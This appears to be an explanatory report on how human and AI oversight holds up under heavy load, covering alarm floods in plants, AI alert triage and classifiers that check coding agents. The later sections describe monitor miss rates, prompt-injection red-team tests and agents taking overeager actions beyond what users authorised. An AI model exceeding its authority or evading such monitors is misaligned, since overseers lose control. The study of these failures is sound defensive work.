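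A better first check can also leave harder cases for the second. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), Edakoth, Howard and colleagues asked 801 untrained people to compare pairs of photographs. Most pairs showed two different people whom commercial face-recognition software would mistake for the same person. The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the pairs that the software accepted only at its looser settings, and 21 percent of the pairs that it also accepted at much stricter settings.

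The stricter settings are still safer overall. Reviewers miss false matches about two and a half times as often under these settings, but there are about a hundred times fewer to catch, so roughly forty times fewer get past review.

Using several AI models as checkers does not avoid the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was whichever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and Kohli estimated that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, using the formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors.

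The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8 percent of the time. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People also disagree about many of the items, so "wrong" sometimes means siding with a human minority. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, were old by late 2026. The exact number of effective votes may not apply to monitors for agents, but a plant that adds a second and third AI monitor should not assume that it has three independent checks.

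### One bad sensor, two wrong judgements

The agent and the overseer can also make the same mistake because they read the same data. In the example of the distillation column with the stuck level sensor, the agent asks permission to have someone clear the outlet pipe and cites the false reading as evidence. The overseer checks the control-room screen, sees the same reading and approves. The log records two judgements that agree, but both depend on the same faulty sensor.

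Suppose the agent and the overseer each misjudge 10 percent of upsets when the data are good, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then wrong in 1 percent of those upsets. If a faulty sensor misleads them both in 5 percent of all upsets, the joint failure rate rises to about 6 percent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Training the overseer to misjudge only 5 percent of upsets when the data are good would lower the joint rate only to about 5.5 percent. An independent measurement, such as the flow in and out of the column, would reduce joint failures much more.

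On the Boeing 737 MAX, bad readings from one faulty sensor both triggered automatic nose-down movements and set off misleading warnings in the cockpit.

An agent's own summary can also become a shared input. An overseer who reads only "outlet blocked, level normal" has no data to dispute it with. If the agent has left out the flow records, the overseer can only confirm that the agent's conclusion follows from the summary.

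### Taking over from an agent

When an agent cannot continue, it often hands the problem to its overseer. But the more an automatic system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents.

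Operators can lose their skill and their awareness of the situation separately. Skill fades over months, as an operator who no longer balances a column by hand forgets how it responds. Even a highly skilled operator can lose awareness within minutes while attending to something else. Practice restores skill, but to regain awareness the operator needs time to work out what has happened, and a handover during an upset rarely allows much.

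The column with the stuck sensor is empty after 20 minutes. If the agent investigates for 15 minutes before asking for help, the overseer has five minutes to learn what the agent has tried, notice that the level reading is wrong and reduce the outflow. An agent that asks at the start leaves the overseer much more time, but it also asks about many problems it could have solved alone. The pilots of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning began.

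Handovers also leave the difficult cases to the overseer. If an agent can handle 95 percent of upsets, the overseer gets the other 5 percent, which are likely to be the strangest. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval when its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated blocks are a reasonable sign of trouble, but a user who has hardly seen a prompt all day then has to judge the actions of an agent that has just been trying things the classifier flagged as dangerous.

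The argument is strong for pilots and plant operators, whom researchers have studied for decades, but the evidence for people who supervise AI agents is newer and less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite the relevant example of experienced developers who had become distant from the code they had to review. They also cite a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is weak evidence of how an overseer would handle an emergency. None of these studies measured how well overseers take over from an agent after months of uneventful supervision.

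### An AI judge that caught 55 percent

One response to tired overseers is to have another AI model do the checking. How well this works depends on the model's accuracy, which designers sometimes assume without measuring. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, studied a lightweight statistical monitor that watches every step an agent takes and passes doubtful cases to an AI judge. The original analysis assumed the judge would detect 90 percent of failures and wrongly flag 2 percent of healthy cases.

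Dubey then tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8 percent of failures (95 percent confidence interval: 44 to 65 percent) and wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of healthy cases. When these figures replaced the assumed ones, the design recovered 43 percent of detection instead of 82 percent.

The difference also matters to the person who receives the flags. Suppose the judge checks 1,000 steps and 10 of them are failures.

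| | Assumed judge | Measured judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 9 | about 5 |
| Healthy steps flagged | about 20 | about 51 |
| Share of flags that are real | 31% | 10% |

The overseer would receive about twice as many flags as planned, but little more than half as many would point to real failures. Manzey and colleagues found in their simulated chemical plant that, at 10 percent, many people start to ignore warnings when they are busy. An inaccurate judge can therefore miss failures itself and also weaken the human check behind it.

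Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a stronger judge would probably do better. But the same test supports keeping even a mediocre judge alongside the statistical monitor, because the two missed different kinds of failure and together caught more than either did alone. Gemini caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal and only 18 percent of those in which somebody had corrupted the agent's information. The monitor caught all of the corrupted cases.

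### Where a second check does help

People and AI models often make different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of doctors and language models on 2,133 written medical cases, in which the doctors' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. This suggests that a careful human reviewer can add more to an AI model than a second model can.

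Human overseers may catch missing information that AI judges overlook. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges checking clinical notes were much worse at detecting what a note had left out than at checking what it contained. In another study, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and errors. That rate is low and the tasks were different, but a doctor who catches a quarter of the omissions still adds something to a judge that catches hardly any. In an alarm flood, the equivalent would be noticing that an alarm should have sounded and did not.

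The face-recognition experiment is a stronger example. Even at the strictest settings, untrained reviewers caught about 80 percent of the software's false matches. The four products tested were similarly accurate, but on the hardest pairs, reviewers wrongly accepted nearly twice as many from some products as from others. A buyer who looks only at the software's accuracy could therefore choose a product whose errors people find hard to spot.

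The reviewers also wrongly rejected 33 percent of the true matches. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 matches were false, they would catch about eight and wrongly reject about 330 true ones. A high catch rate is much easier to achieve when there is no penalty for wrongly rejecting true matches. Ordinary reviewers would probably reject fewer, because the experiment used unusually difficult true matches and most of its pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different".

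Edakoth and colleagues also hid the software's decision from the reviewers, which kept the two judgements independent. That independence can be lost when a person and a model interact. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, researchers looked at 58 cases in which a doctor and a language model each listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included every one of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it answered second, and in 3 percent when it answered first.

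Doctors are open to the same influence. In another trial, incorrect advice from a model lowered their accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had 20 hours of training in using AI. An approval prompt puts the overseer in the same position, since the agent proposes an answer before the overseer starts to think about the problem.

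## Which changes to alarm systems help operators?

A second reviewer can do little for an operator who still has too many alarms to handle, so plants usually start by changing the alarms themselves. Suppose the feed pump of the distillation column trips (stops automatically) and the operator receives 60 alarms in ten minutes. The table shows six common remedies applied in turn to those alarms. The numbers are invented.

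| Remedy | What it takes off the operator's main list | Alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 60 |
| Rationalization | 14 that duplicate others or need no action | 46 |
| Deadbands and delays | 16 repeats from two readings hovering at their limits | 30 |
| Priorities | Nothing, but 2 alarms now stand out as urgent | 30 |
| Grouping by first cause | 18 consequences of the stopped pump that need no separate response | 12 |
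| Shelving | 2 from an analyser that is waiting for repair | 10 |
| State-based suppression | 5 from a unit that the operator has shut down | 5 |

The last five alarms are for the stopped pump, a high level in the upstream tank, a low level and a high temperature in the column, and a leaking seal on another pump. The leak is unrelated to the trip, and the operator could easily have missed its alarm among the original 60.

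### What each remedy could hide

Rationalization comes first because there is no point in ranking or grouping an alarm that should not exist. E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* describes the usual workshop, in which one or two experienced operators, a process engineer, a controls engineer and a facilitator justify each alarm. They record its likely cause, the right response and ways to confirm that it is valid, such as comparing it with other measurements. Step Change in Safety's offshore guidance, *Human Factors*, adds that an alarm should not duplicate another.

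Removing duplicate alarms carries some risk. When a pump's motor stops, it can set off alarms for the stopped motor, low flow and low pressure, so a team might reasonably keep only the first. But if the shaft between the motor and the pump breaks, the motor keeps running, and only the low-flow or low-pressure alarm would reveal the fault.

A deadband separates the point where an alarm starts from the point where it clears. If a tank's low-level alarm starts at 20 percent and clears at 23, a level wobbling between 19 and 21 sets it off once instead of every few seconds. A delay holds back an alarm until a reading has been past its limit for, say, ten seconds. This removes brief false alarms but also postpones real ones. Ten seconds hardly matters for a tank that takes 20 minutes to fill, but could be too long for a compressor. A delay can also hide the repeated short spikes an instrument may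 produce as it starts to fail.

An operator in an alarm flood may never get to the low-priority alarms, even though prioritizing doesn't remove them. Engineers usually set priorities in advance, considering one fault at a time, but an alarm's importance can depend on what else has failed. For example, an alarm for the standby pump's power supply deserves a low priority when the main pump is running and a much higher one after the main pump has stopped.

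Grouping alarms by first cause puts the alarms for a fault's consequences under the alarm for the fault itself. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) gives the example of a system that shows "pump trip" and holds back "low flow". *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, describes a similar method that combines several basic alarms into one alarm for a whole system.

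Grouping can hide a second fault that has the same symptoms as the first. Suppose a pump fails and the operator starts the standby pump, but a closed valve keeps the flow low. If the system still groups the low flow under the first pump's failure, the operator gets no new alarm. Designers can prevent this by adding an alarm for when an expected event does not happen. In this case, the alarm would go off if the flow did not recover within a minute of the standby pump starting.

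The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) suggests a cheaper aid for plants that cannot afford to review every alarm. After a trip, the system highlights the alarms that do not normally follow one, so the leaking seal would stand out. The operator would lose no information because the other alarms stay on the screen.

Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a fixed time, after which it returns automatically. It suits the broken analyser because the operator already knows about the fault. It is riskier when the plant is changing. An operator who shelves the low-flow alarm for an hour because the pump has stopped will get no warning if the standby pump fails 20 minutes later. The next shift may not know that the alarm is shelved.

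State-based suppression automates a similar choice. Engineers define states such as starting up, running and shut down, and decide which alarms apply in each. In its advice on well operations, IOGP (2024), the international association of oil and gas producers, treats the states, the transitions between them and the alarm logic as separate parts of the design. The fuel company CHS reports in BIC Magazine's *CHS Merkel explains the dynamics of dynamic alarm* that it used this method across a refinery and had fewer alarm floods.

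The method can silence dozens of alarms at once, so a mistake about the state is serious. If a faulty signal indicates that a running pump has stopped, the system will suppress that pump's alarms while the operator still needs them. Requiring two independent measurements, such as motor current and flow, makes this less likely.

### A test with eleven ethylene operators

A shorter alarm list does not necessarily make an operator's work easier, and easier work does not necessarily improve control of the plant. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022) reports the best direct test of how alarm numbers, workload and plant control are affected. Eleven working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant handled simulated emergencies on a detailed model of their own process. The research team describes the method more fully in *How Good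 Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021).

Each emergency began when a refrigeration compressor tripped. The operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and shutting off pumps while surplus gas burned at the flare. The operator also had to find one valve that stayed open although the display showed it closed. There was a similar false reading at Milford Haven, but the valve there had failed shut.

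The researchers varied the number of alarms and how much the operator had to do by hand. State-based alarms cut the number of alarms from about 250 to about 5. An automatic program called safe park did most of the isolation, which cut the operator's control moves from about 120 to about 8. After each run, the operators rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire covering mental effort, time pressure and frustration. The simulator recorded how much gas went to the flare from the first alarm until the operator identified the bad valve.

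| Change | From | To | Felt workload | Gas flared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based alarms | about 250 alarms | about 5 alarms | Lower | About the same |
| Safe park | about 120 moves | about 8 moves | Lower | Lower |

Removing 98 percent of the alarms made the emergency feel easier without measurably reducing the loss of material. One likely reason is that the operators still had to make about 120 moves unless safe park made them. The shorter alarm list also didn't correct the false valve reading. However, with only eleven operators, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

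The journal paper's abstract lists three kinds of alarm system and six scenarios for the experiment, but Chemical Processing describes only two kinds and four scenarios. It seems to leave out the middle condition, ordinary rationalization without state-based suppression.

According to the abstract, both alarm management and automation affected "workload and performance". This finding may be no more favorable to alarm management than the flaring result, because the statistical test considered both outcomes together, and a large change in workload alone could produce a significant result. The paper's highlights list only lower workload as a benefit of state-based alarms. The trade article ends by reporting that the advanced techniques reduced response time, workload and flaring by 35 to 70 percent, which overstates the benefit of the alarms.

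The comparison may also have favoured safe park. The plant had introduced it around 20 years earlier, whereas an alarm list this short was new to the operators. The compressor trip had a written emergency procedure, and the operators knew that a valve would fail, though not which one. Safe park would be less useful in an upset that nobody had programmed it to handle.

### Older tests found small gains

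Reducing the number of alarms barely changed operators' performance in a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission experiment, which used six two-person crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about 50 percent, and removing redundant alarms as well cut it by about 75 percent. The crews preferred the shortest list and did not identify any important information missing from it, but they detected and handled the disturbances well with every version of the list.

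The researchers thought this was because all the alarm systems were fairly well designed, the control room offered plenty of other information, and the crews changed how they gathered it. Alarm reduction may therefore help more in a control room with a bad alarm system. Testing this fairly is harder, because few researchers would deliberately build a bad system for comparison, and the Halden team chose not to.

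The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reviewed earlier experiments, whose results did not agree. In one with seven crews, operators detected 81 percent of events that occurred early in a scenario but only 51 percent of those that occurred late. Filtering out about half the alarms made little difference. In another, nine crews did not identify the first fault any faster with a system that prioritized alarms automatically, but they found a second fault faster in three of four scenarios. In a third, suppressing the alarms that normally follow a trip halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed.

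The last two results suggest that alarm reduction is most useful for finding a second problem, such as the leaking seal. Even in that case, one operator objected to losing the usual alarms, because their timing helped the crew understand what was happening. The Halden crews wanted suppressed alarms kept on a separate list that they could open when needed, which seems a good compromise.

The layout of alarms can matter as well as their number. In one experiment, 24 trainees from the chemical industry performed worse with a scrolling list of alarms than with alarms in fixed positions, especially when there were many alarms. At Halden, crews often stopped scrolling through their alarm list when their workload rose. They recommended keeping the most important alarms in fixed positions and using the list for details such as the order of events.

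### AI advice in the control room

An AI system between the alarms and the operator can shorten the alarm list, diagnose the fault and recommend a response. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The participants, most of them chemical engineering students, were split into four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had improved alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI advice as well. In the hardest of three scenarios, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

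The improved alarms were probably a modest change. The 2025 paper calls them "rationalization", but *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference mainly as colours for low, medium and high priority. The group with these alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups did. Such ratings measure what people liked, not how well they controlled the plant.

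*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 people who had advice from an AI (not a language model) with 23 who did not. One part of the AI used physical equations and probabilities to predict the plant's condition for the next ten minutes and choose the action with the best expected result. Another part, trained by trial and error, picked an exact setting. For a fault in the nitrogen supply, for example, the first part recommended a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the second chose 5.6. The system would have ignored any value from the second part that fell outside the recommended range.

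The abstract reports better performance and lower cognitive workload with AI advice, but the evidence for lower workload is weak. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the six components, only frustration was clearly lower, and one significant result in six comparisons could be chance.

The evidence is stronger that people with AI advice understood the situation less well. During the scenarios, the researchers asked participants about the state of the plant and what would happen next. The AI group scored significantly lower overall, though afterwards both groups rated their own awareness about equally. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators know less about the current situation when automation does more of the work.

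A simpler aid predicts alarms before they sound. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested one with 61 chemical engineering students, who diagnosed faults in a simulated column with and without it. The predictions gave an average of 28 seconds' notice.

The students took an average of 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis with early warnings, compared with 144 seconds without them. Their accuracy score was 0.65 with the warnings and 0.70 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adhitya and colleagues point out that the warnings gave students the same information sooner, so there was little reason to expect a more accurate diagnosis.

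With early warnings, the 20 weakest students became faster but less accurate, and their score fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The 21 strongest scored 0.94 with or without the warnings. The researchers formed these groups from the results, so a new experiment needs to confirm the decline. If it is real, early warnings may encourage people who are unsure of the cause to settle on one too soon.

### Filtering alert storms in the cloud

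Cloud companies handle far more alerts than control rooms do. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied an unnamed internet company where more than 70 percent of systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Their system identifies noise with little computation by adding an artificial alert that fires every minute and looking for real alerts that keep occurring alongside it. It filters these out because an alert that is almost always on is little help in detecting a new problem.

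A language model would be too slow and expensive for this step, so it receives only the remaining alerts. It uses the company's manuals and past incident records to write a summary with a likely cause and remedy. If no action seems necessary, the engineers receive nothing.

The filter removed 94 to 95 percent of alerts in most tests on four services, and 95.5 percent in the best test. On one gaming service, daily alerts fell from 300,000 to about 15,000, which is still around 100 every ten minutes. If one person had to read them all, that would be ten times the industrial threshold for a flood. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the summaries.

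Removing so many alerts risks losing important ones. The filter's F1 score on the gaming service was 0.92. This score falls both when the filter keeps noise and when it drops critical alerts, so the filter could have dropped anywhere from none to about 15 percent of the critical alerts. The researchers identified critical alerts from engineers' incident reports, so the score leaves out any fault that nobody noticed. The method could also hide a real fault that continues for days, because the fault's alerts would start to resemble permanent noise.

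The most impressive result is that the average time to recover from a failure on the gaming service fell from 156 minutes to 21, which is an improvement in outcomes and not just a smaller count. The fall is so large that the system probably helped, but other changes or easier failures could explain part of it. The system's developers reported the result themselves, and they compared only one service before and after the change.

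AlertGuardian also proposes changes to the rules that create alerts, much as a rationalization team would. Engineers accepted 375 of its 1,174 proposals, or 32 percent. They accepted more than 80 percent of the proposals to remove duplicate rules, but only 8 to 14 percent of those that changed when an alert could sound, such as by silencing it at certain hours. AI can apparently help prepare for a rationalization workshop, but engineers still have to check its work.

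### AI triage of security alerts

Analysts in a security operations centre investigate alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, and most of the alerts turn out to be harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks, connects or explains such alerts.

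One AI agent tested in *SIR-Bench* (2026) caught 97.1 percent of true incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4 percent of false ones. The paper gives rates of 85 to 90 percent and 70 to 80 percent, respectively, for human analysts, but these come from general operational data rather than from people working on the same cases.

If 10 of 1,000 alerts are real, the agent passes on nearly all 10 along with about 263 false ones. The analysts have 73 percent fewer alerts to read, but only about one in 28 is real, so they could still learn to discount the alerts.

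*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines what analysts do with an AI's findings in daily work. Two researchers spent 14 months as analysts in a university's security centre and built an AI assistant there. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report on each alert but could not change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 cases.

The analysts used the assistant to collect evidence but still made many of the decisions themselves. They reused some or all of its text in 91 percent of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67 percent and deleted its recommended action in 34 cases. The assistant was often unsure about alerts that the analysts knew were routine. Fifteen of these alerts concerned a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is common on a campus where students run their own devices.

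Analysts hardly used the model until the researchers added screenshots of the original sources. It handled three cases in the first four weeks, compared with 105 over the next two months. Analysts knew that the model could invent a sentence about a search result, but it could not create the screenshot. A screenshot lets an analyst check what the source showed without repeating the search, though it does not protect against errors in the source itself.

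Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50 percent of their time, based on the analysts' own estimate of how long the work took by hand. Three people accounted for 100 of the 108 cases. The study is good evidence of how analysts used the assistant, but only weak evidence that they made better decisions, because nobody independently checked whether the final verdicts were right.

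Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own product, an agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving an attacker access). In the trial, 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails each (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). Some worked without AI, while others saw the agent's verdicts, including a few that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

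With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 percent of this gain came from hiding the emails that the agent judged harmless, an effect calculated from the analysts' answers because they had actually reviewed every email.

The product currently closes emails without review if it judges them harmless. Bono supports this because analysts tended to agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts anyway. Of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared, analysts who saw its verdict missed 46 percent, compared with 17 percent for analysts working without AI. This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the analysts who saw the verdict still caught the other 54 percent.

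The table shows what happens to 100 malicious emails if the agent misses 20 of them. The last row is calculated from the trial's figures.

| Arrangement | Malicious emails caught |
|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 79 |
| Analysts review only what the agent flags | 70 |
| Analysts see the agent's verdicts and review everything | about 81 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Analysts reviewing only the agent's flags would catch 88 if the agent missed nothing, so the second arrangement can be better or worse than no AI, depending on the agent's accuracy.

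However, reviewing every email takes a lot of time. Suppose 120 of 1,000 emails are malicious, and the agent flags 120 emails but misses 24 of the malicious ones. Analysts would have to read the other 880 to find about 13 more malicious emails. At the trial's average of roughly 50 seconds per email, that is almost an hour of work for each one found. This may be too much for ordinary phishing, but worth it for a department that can approve large payments.

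## Which ways of overseeing agents hold up under load?

An overseer who has to read everything an agent produces will run out of time soonest in an emergency, when the agent is busiest. A useful test of any form of oversight therefore has to overload the overseer and include some bad data. Few published experiments do both. Some forms of oversight have software check the agent's actions, others ration the overseer's attention, and others put the system in a safe state when nobody responds.

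### Checking an agent's actions in a simulated plant

*OperAItor*, the simulated chemical process with 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, is the closest to a control-room test. Six of the interlocks stop the whole plant. The researchers ran 20 fault scenarios, half with a single fault and half with two or three. With no agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

The agent could change the controllers' targets or the feed rate, start a standby pump, or operate equipment such as emergency cooling. It could not bypass an interlock. Each command first had to pass one of five checks:

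- no check, except that the command was one the plant could carry out
- an AI judge, which was a second call to the same model
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes
- fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating procedure
- the fixed rules followed by a simulation

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the first column, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. In the other columns, the agent acted again after its first decision only when a top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed.

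| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| AI judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

With checked actions, the three stronger models cut the stops from 18 to between five and eight, as stated in the paper's summary. But the same models had only seven stops without any check when they made fewer decisions, so most of the improvement came from having an agent. Each scenario ran only once for each combination, so a difference between five stops and seven could easily be chance.

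The remaining stops mostly came from the same seven scenarios, four with a loss of cooling and three with a leaking drum. For the four cooling failures, the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. No check on the agent's commands can help in these cases. The best an agent can do is shut the plant down in an orderly way or call a person early.

Fixed rules helped the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, far more than the others, cutting its stops from 13 to seven. In the four scenarios with one failed pump, Llama did nothing when there was no check, but it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes when the rules were in place. Blocking bad commands can't explain that change, because blocking can't make a model act. Under the rules, Llama also had to fill in a structured record for each command and was told what was missing, and this guidance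 probably explains much of the improvement.

Llama had 15 stops with the AI judge and 13 without it. With one run per scenario, this is weak evidence that the judge did harm, but there is little sign in the table that it helped. A judge that is the same model as the agent is likely to share its misunderstandings.

A good check can prevent an agent from making a fault worse. When a drum leaked, GPT-5 nano, acting repeatedly without a check, lowered the drum's target level, so the controller drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent. The simulation check led to a lower feed rate and a higher temperature target, which together kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

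### A frozen clock and a perfect forecast

The experiment makes these checks look better than they would in a real flood, partly because the plant's clock stopped while the agent and the check were working. GPT-5 nano took an average of 8 seconds per decision with no check, 28 with fixed rules and 118 with a simulation. Qwen3 8B, running on a local computer, took 398 seconds with rules and simulation together.

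When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails, the simulated plant stops in about seven minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm this fault. GPT-5 nano would still have had time for a simulated check, but Qwen's decision would have arrived more than a minute and a half after the plant stopped.

The second is that the simulation began from the true state of the plant, including any value that a faulty sensor was misreporting. A real plant would have to start its simulation from sensor readings. In the distillation column with the stuck level reading, the simulation would treat the bottom of the column as half full when it was nearly empty, and would pass actions that only made sense in a half-full column. The interlocks in OperAItor also responded to the true state, which a real interlock can do only if it has a separate, working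 sensor.

Fixed rules depend less on live data. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) tested software that compares an agent's proposal with the plant's engineering diagrams. It checks whether the valve or pump exists, whether an agent can operate it, and what lies downstream. It also has a list of forbidden actions for each plant. In five simulated settings, language models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70 percent of runs, and the software caught every invalid proposal of the kinds its rules covered.

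The result is reassuring about the software but gives little evidence about unsafe actions that nobody thought to write a rule for. Closing a real, working valve at the wrong moment would pass if the list did not forbid it. A stuck sensor can cause this kind of mistake by giving the agent a wrong reason to take a legitimate action.

Rules can also require evidence. In OperAItor, an agent can change a controller's target only after showing that the measurement behind the change has been verified. In the column, this would help only if verifying the level meant comparing it with the flows in and out, because rereading the stuck sensor would give 52 percent again.

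### A two-stage reviewer for coding agents

Claude Code's automatic mode is the best-documented check on agents in everyday use. It first sorts actions by how much harm they could do. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to the classifier from the trial with 1,053 testers.

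The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this point. If the first stage flags an action, the second considers it again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
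| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" here means that the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised, for example by deleting code branches on a shared server after a vague request to clean up.

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more real dangers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the table's rates for overeager actions apply. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and wrongly block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch about eight and wrongly block 40. A person reviewing every block would find a dangerous action in about one of every 100 with the first stage alone, and in one of every six with both. For an overseer with little time, avoiding 800 interruptions is probably worth missing one more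 dangerous action, unless that action could do irreparable damage.

The 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to, so more accurate detection of dangerous commands would not prevent those misses.

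The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve something, and an attacker's text on a web page doesn't reach it. But withholding tool results also limits what the classifier can do about bad data. If an agent restarts the wrong server because a monitoring reading is frozen, the classifier cannot see the reading, so it can judge whether the user authorised a restart but not whether the restart is a mistake.

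### Tests by outsiders and evidence from real sessions

In a two-week exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of attacks, down from 12 percent. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the final test, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

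A second outside test provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost all the attacks without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks, ten times each, using instructions hidden in web pages and other material that the agent reads. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in automatic mode, but only about two in 2,160 attempts (0.09 percent) succeeded when the same test ran without the classifier.

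The same test gives stronger evidence for automatic review in a competing product, OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8 percent of the time when its automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of roughly two-thirds.

In the field comparison, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of automatic ones contained serious unrequested harm. The comparison has a selection problem because users chose their own mode, and also because both percentages are shares of sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had already flagged. The company did not publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

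Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the monitoring flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. Then about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would contain serious harm, and automatic mode would be very slightly worse. Automatic mode may well have a lower rate of serious harm in reality, especially given how poorly the testers did, but these two percentages are not enough to establish that.

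None of this evidence comes from an incident with many alerts and failing data. The classifier still has advantages under load because its catch rate does not fall in long sessions and a company can run more copies of it when there are more agents to check.

### What happens when the reviewer gives up

Claude Code returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. When an agent runs unattended, no one is available to give approval, so Claude Code ends the process instead.

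On an ordinary day, an agent should rarely reach either limit by mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 wrong blocks. Three wrong blocks in a row would take more than 15 million actions on average, assuming each action has the same independent chance *p* = 0.004 of being blocked. The formula for that average is (1 − *p*³) / (*p*³ × (1 − *p*)).

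During an outage, *p* may be much higher. An agent repairing a live system needs to restart services, change shared settings and deploy new code. The classifier's default rules block several such actions unless the user has clearly authorised them. If half of the agent's actions were blocked, the formula gives an average of 14 actions before control returns to a person. Blocks also tend to come in runs, because an agent may try several versions of the same forbidden step.

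Suppose 30 agents are working on the same outage, each taking one action a minute. Most would hand control back within half an hour, all to the same engineer, who would then have to judge individual shell commands. The San Francisco power cut followed the same pattern, with cars instead of coding agents. The rule is sensible for one developer with one agent, but when a team relies on many agents in an emergency, it sends people the most work, in the form they handle worst, when they have the least time.

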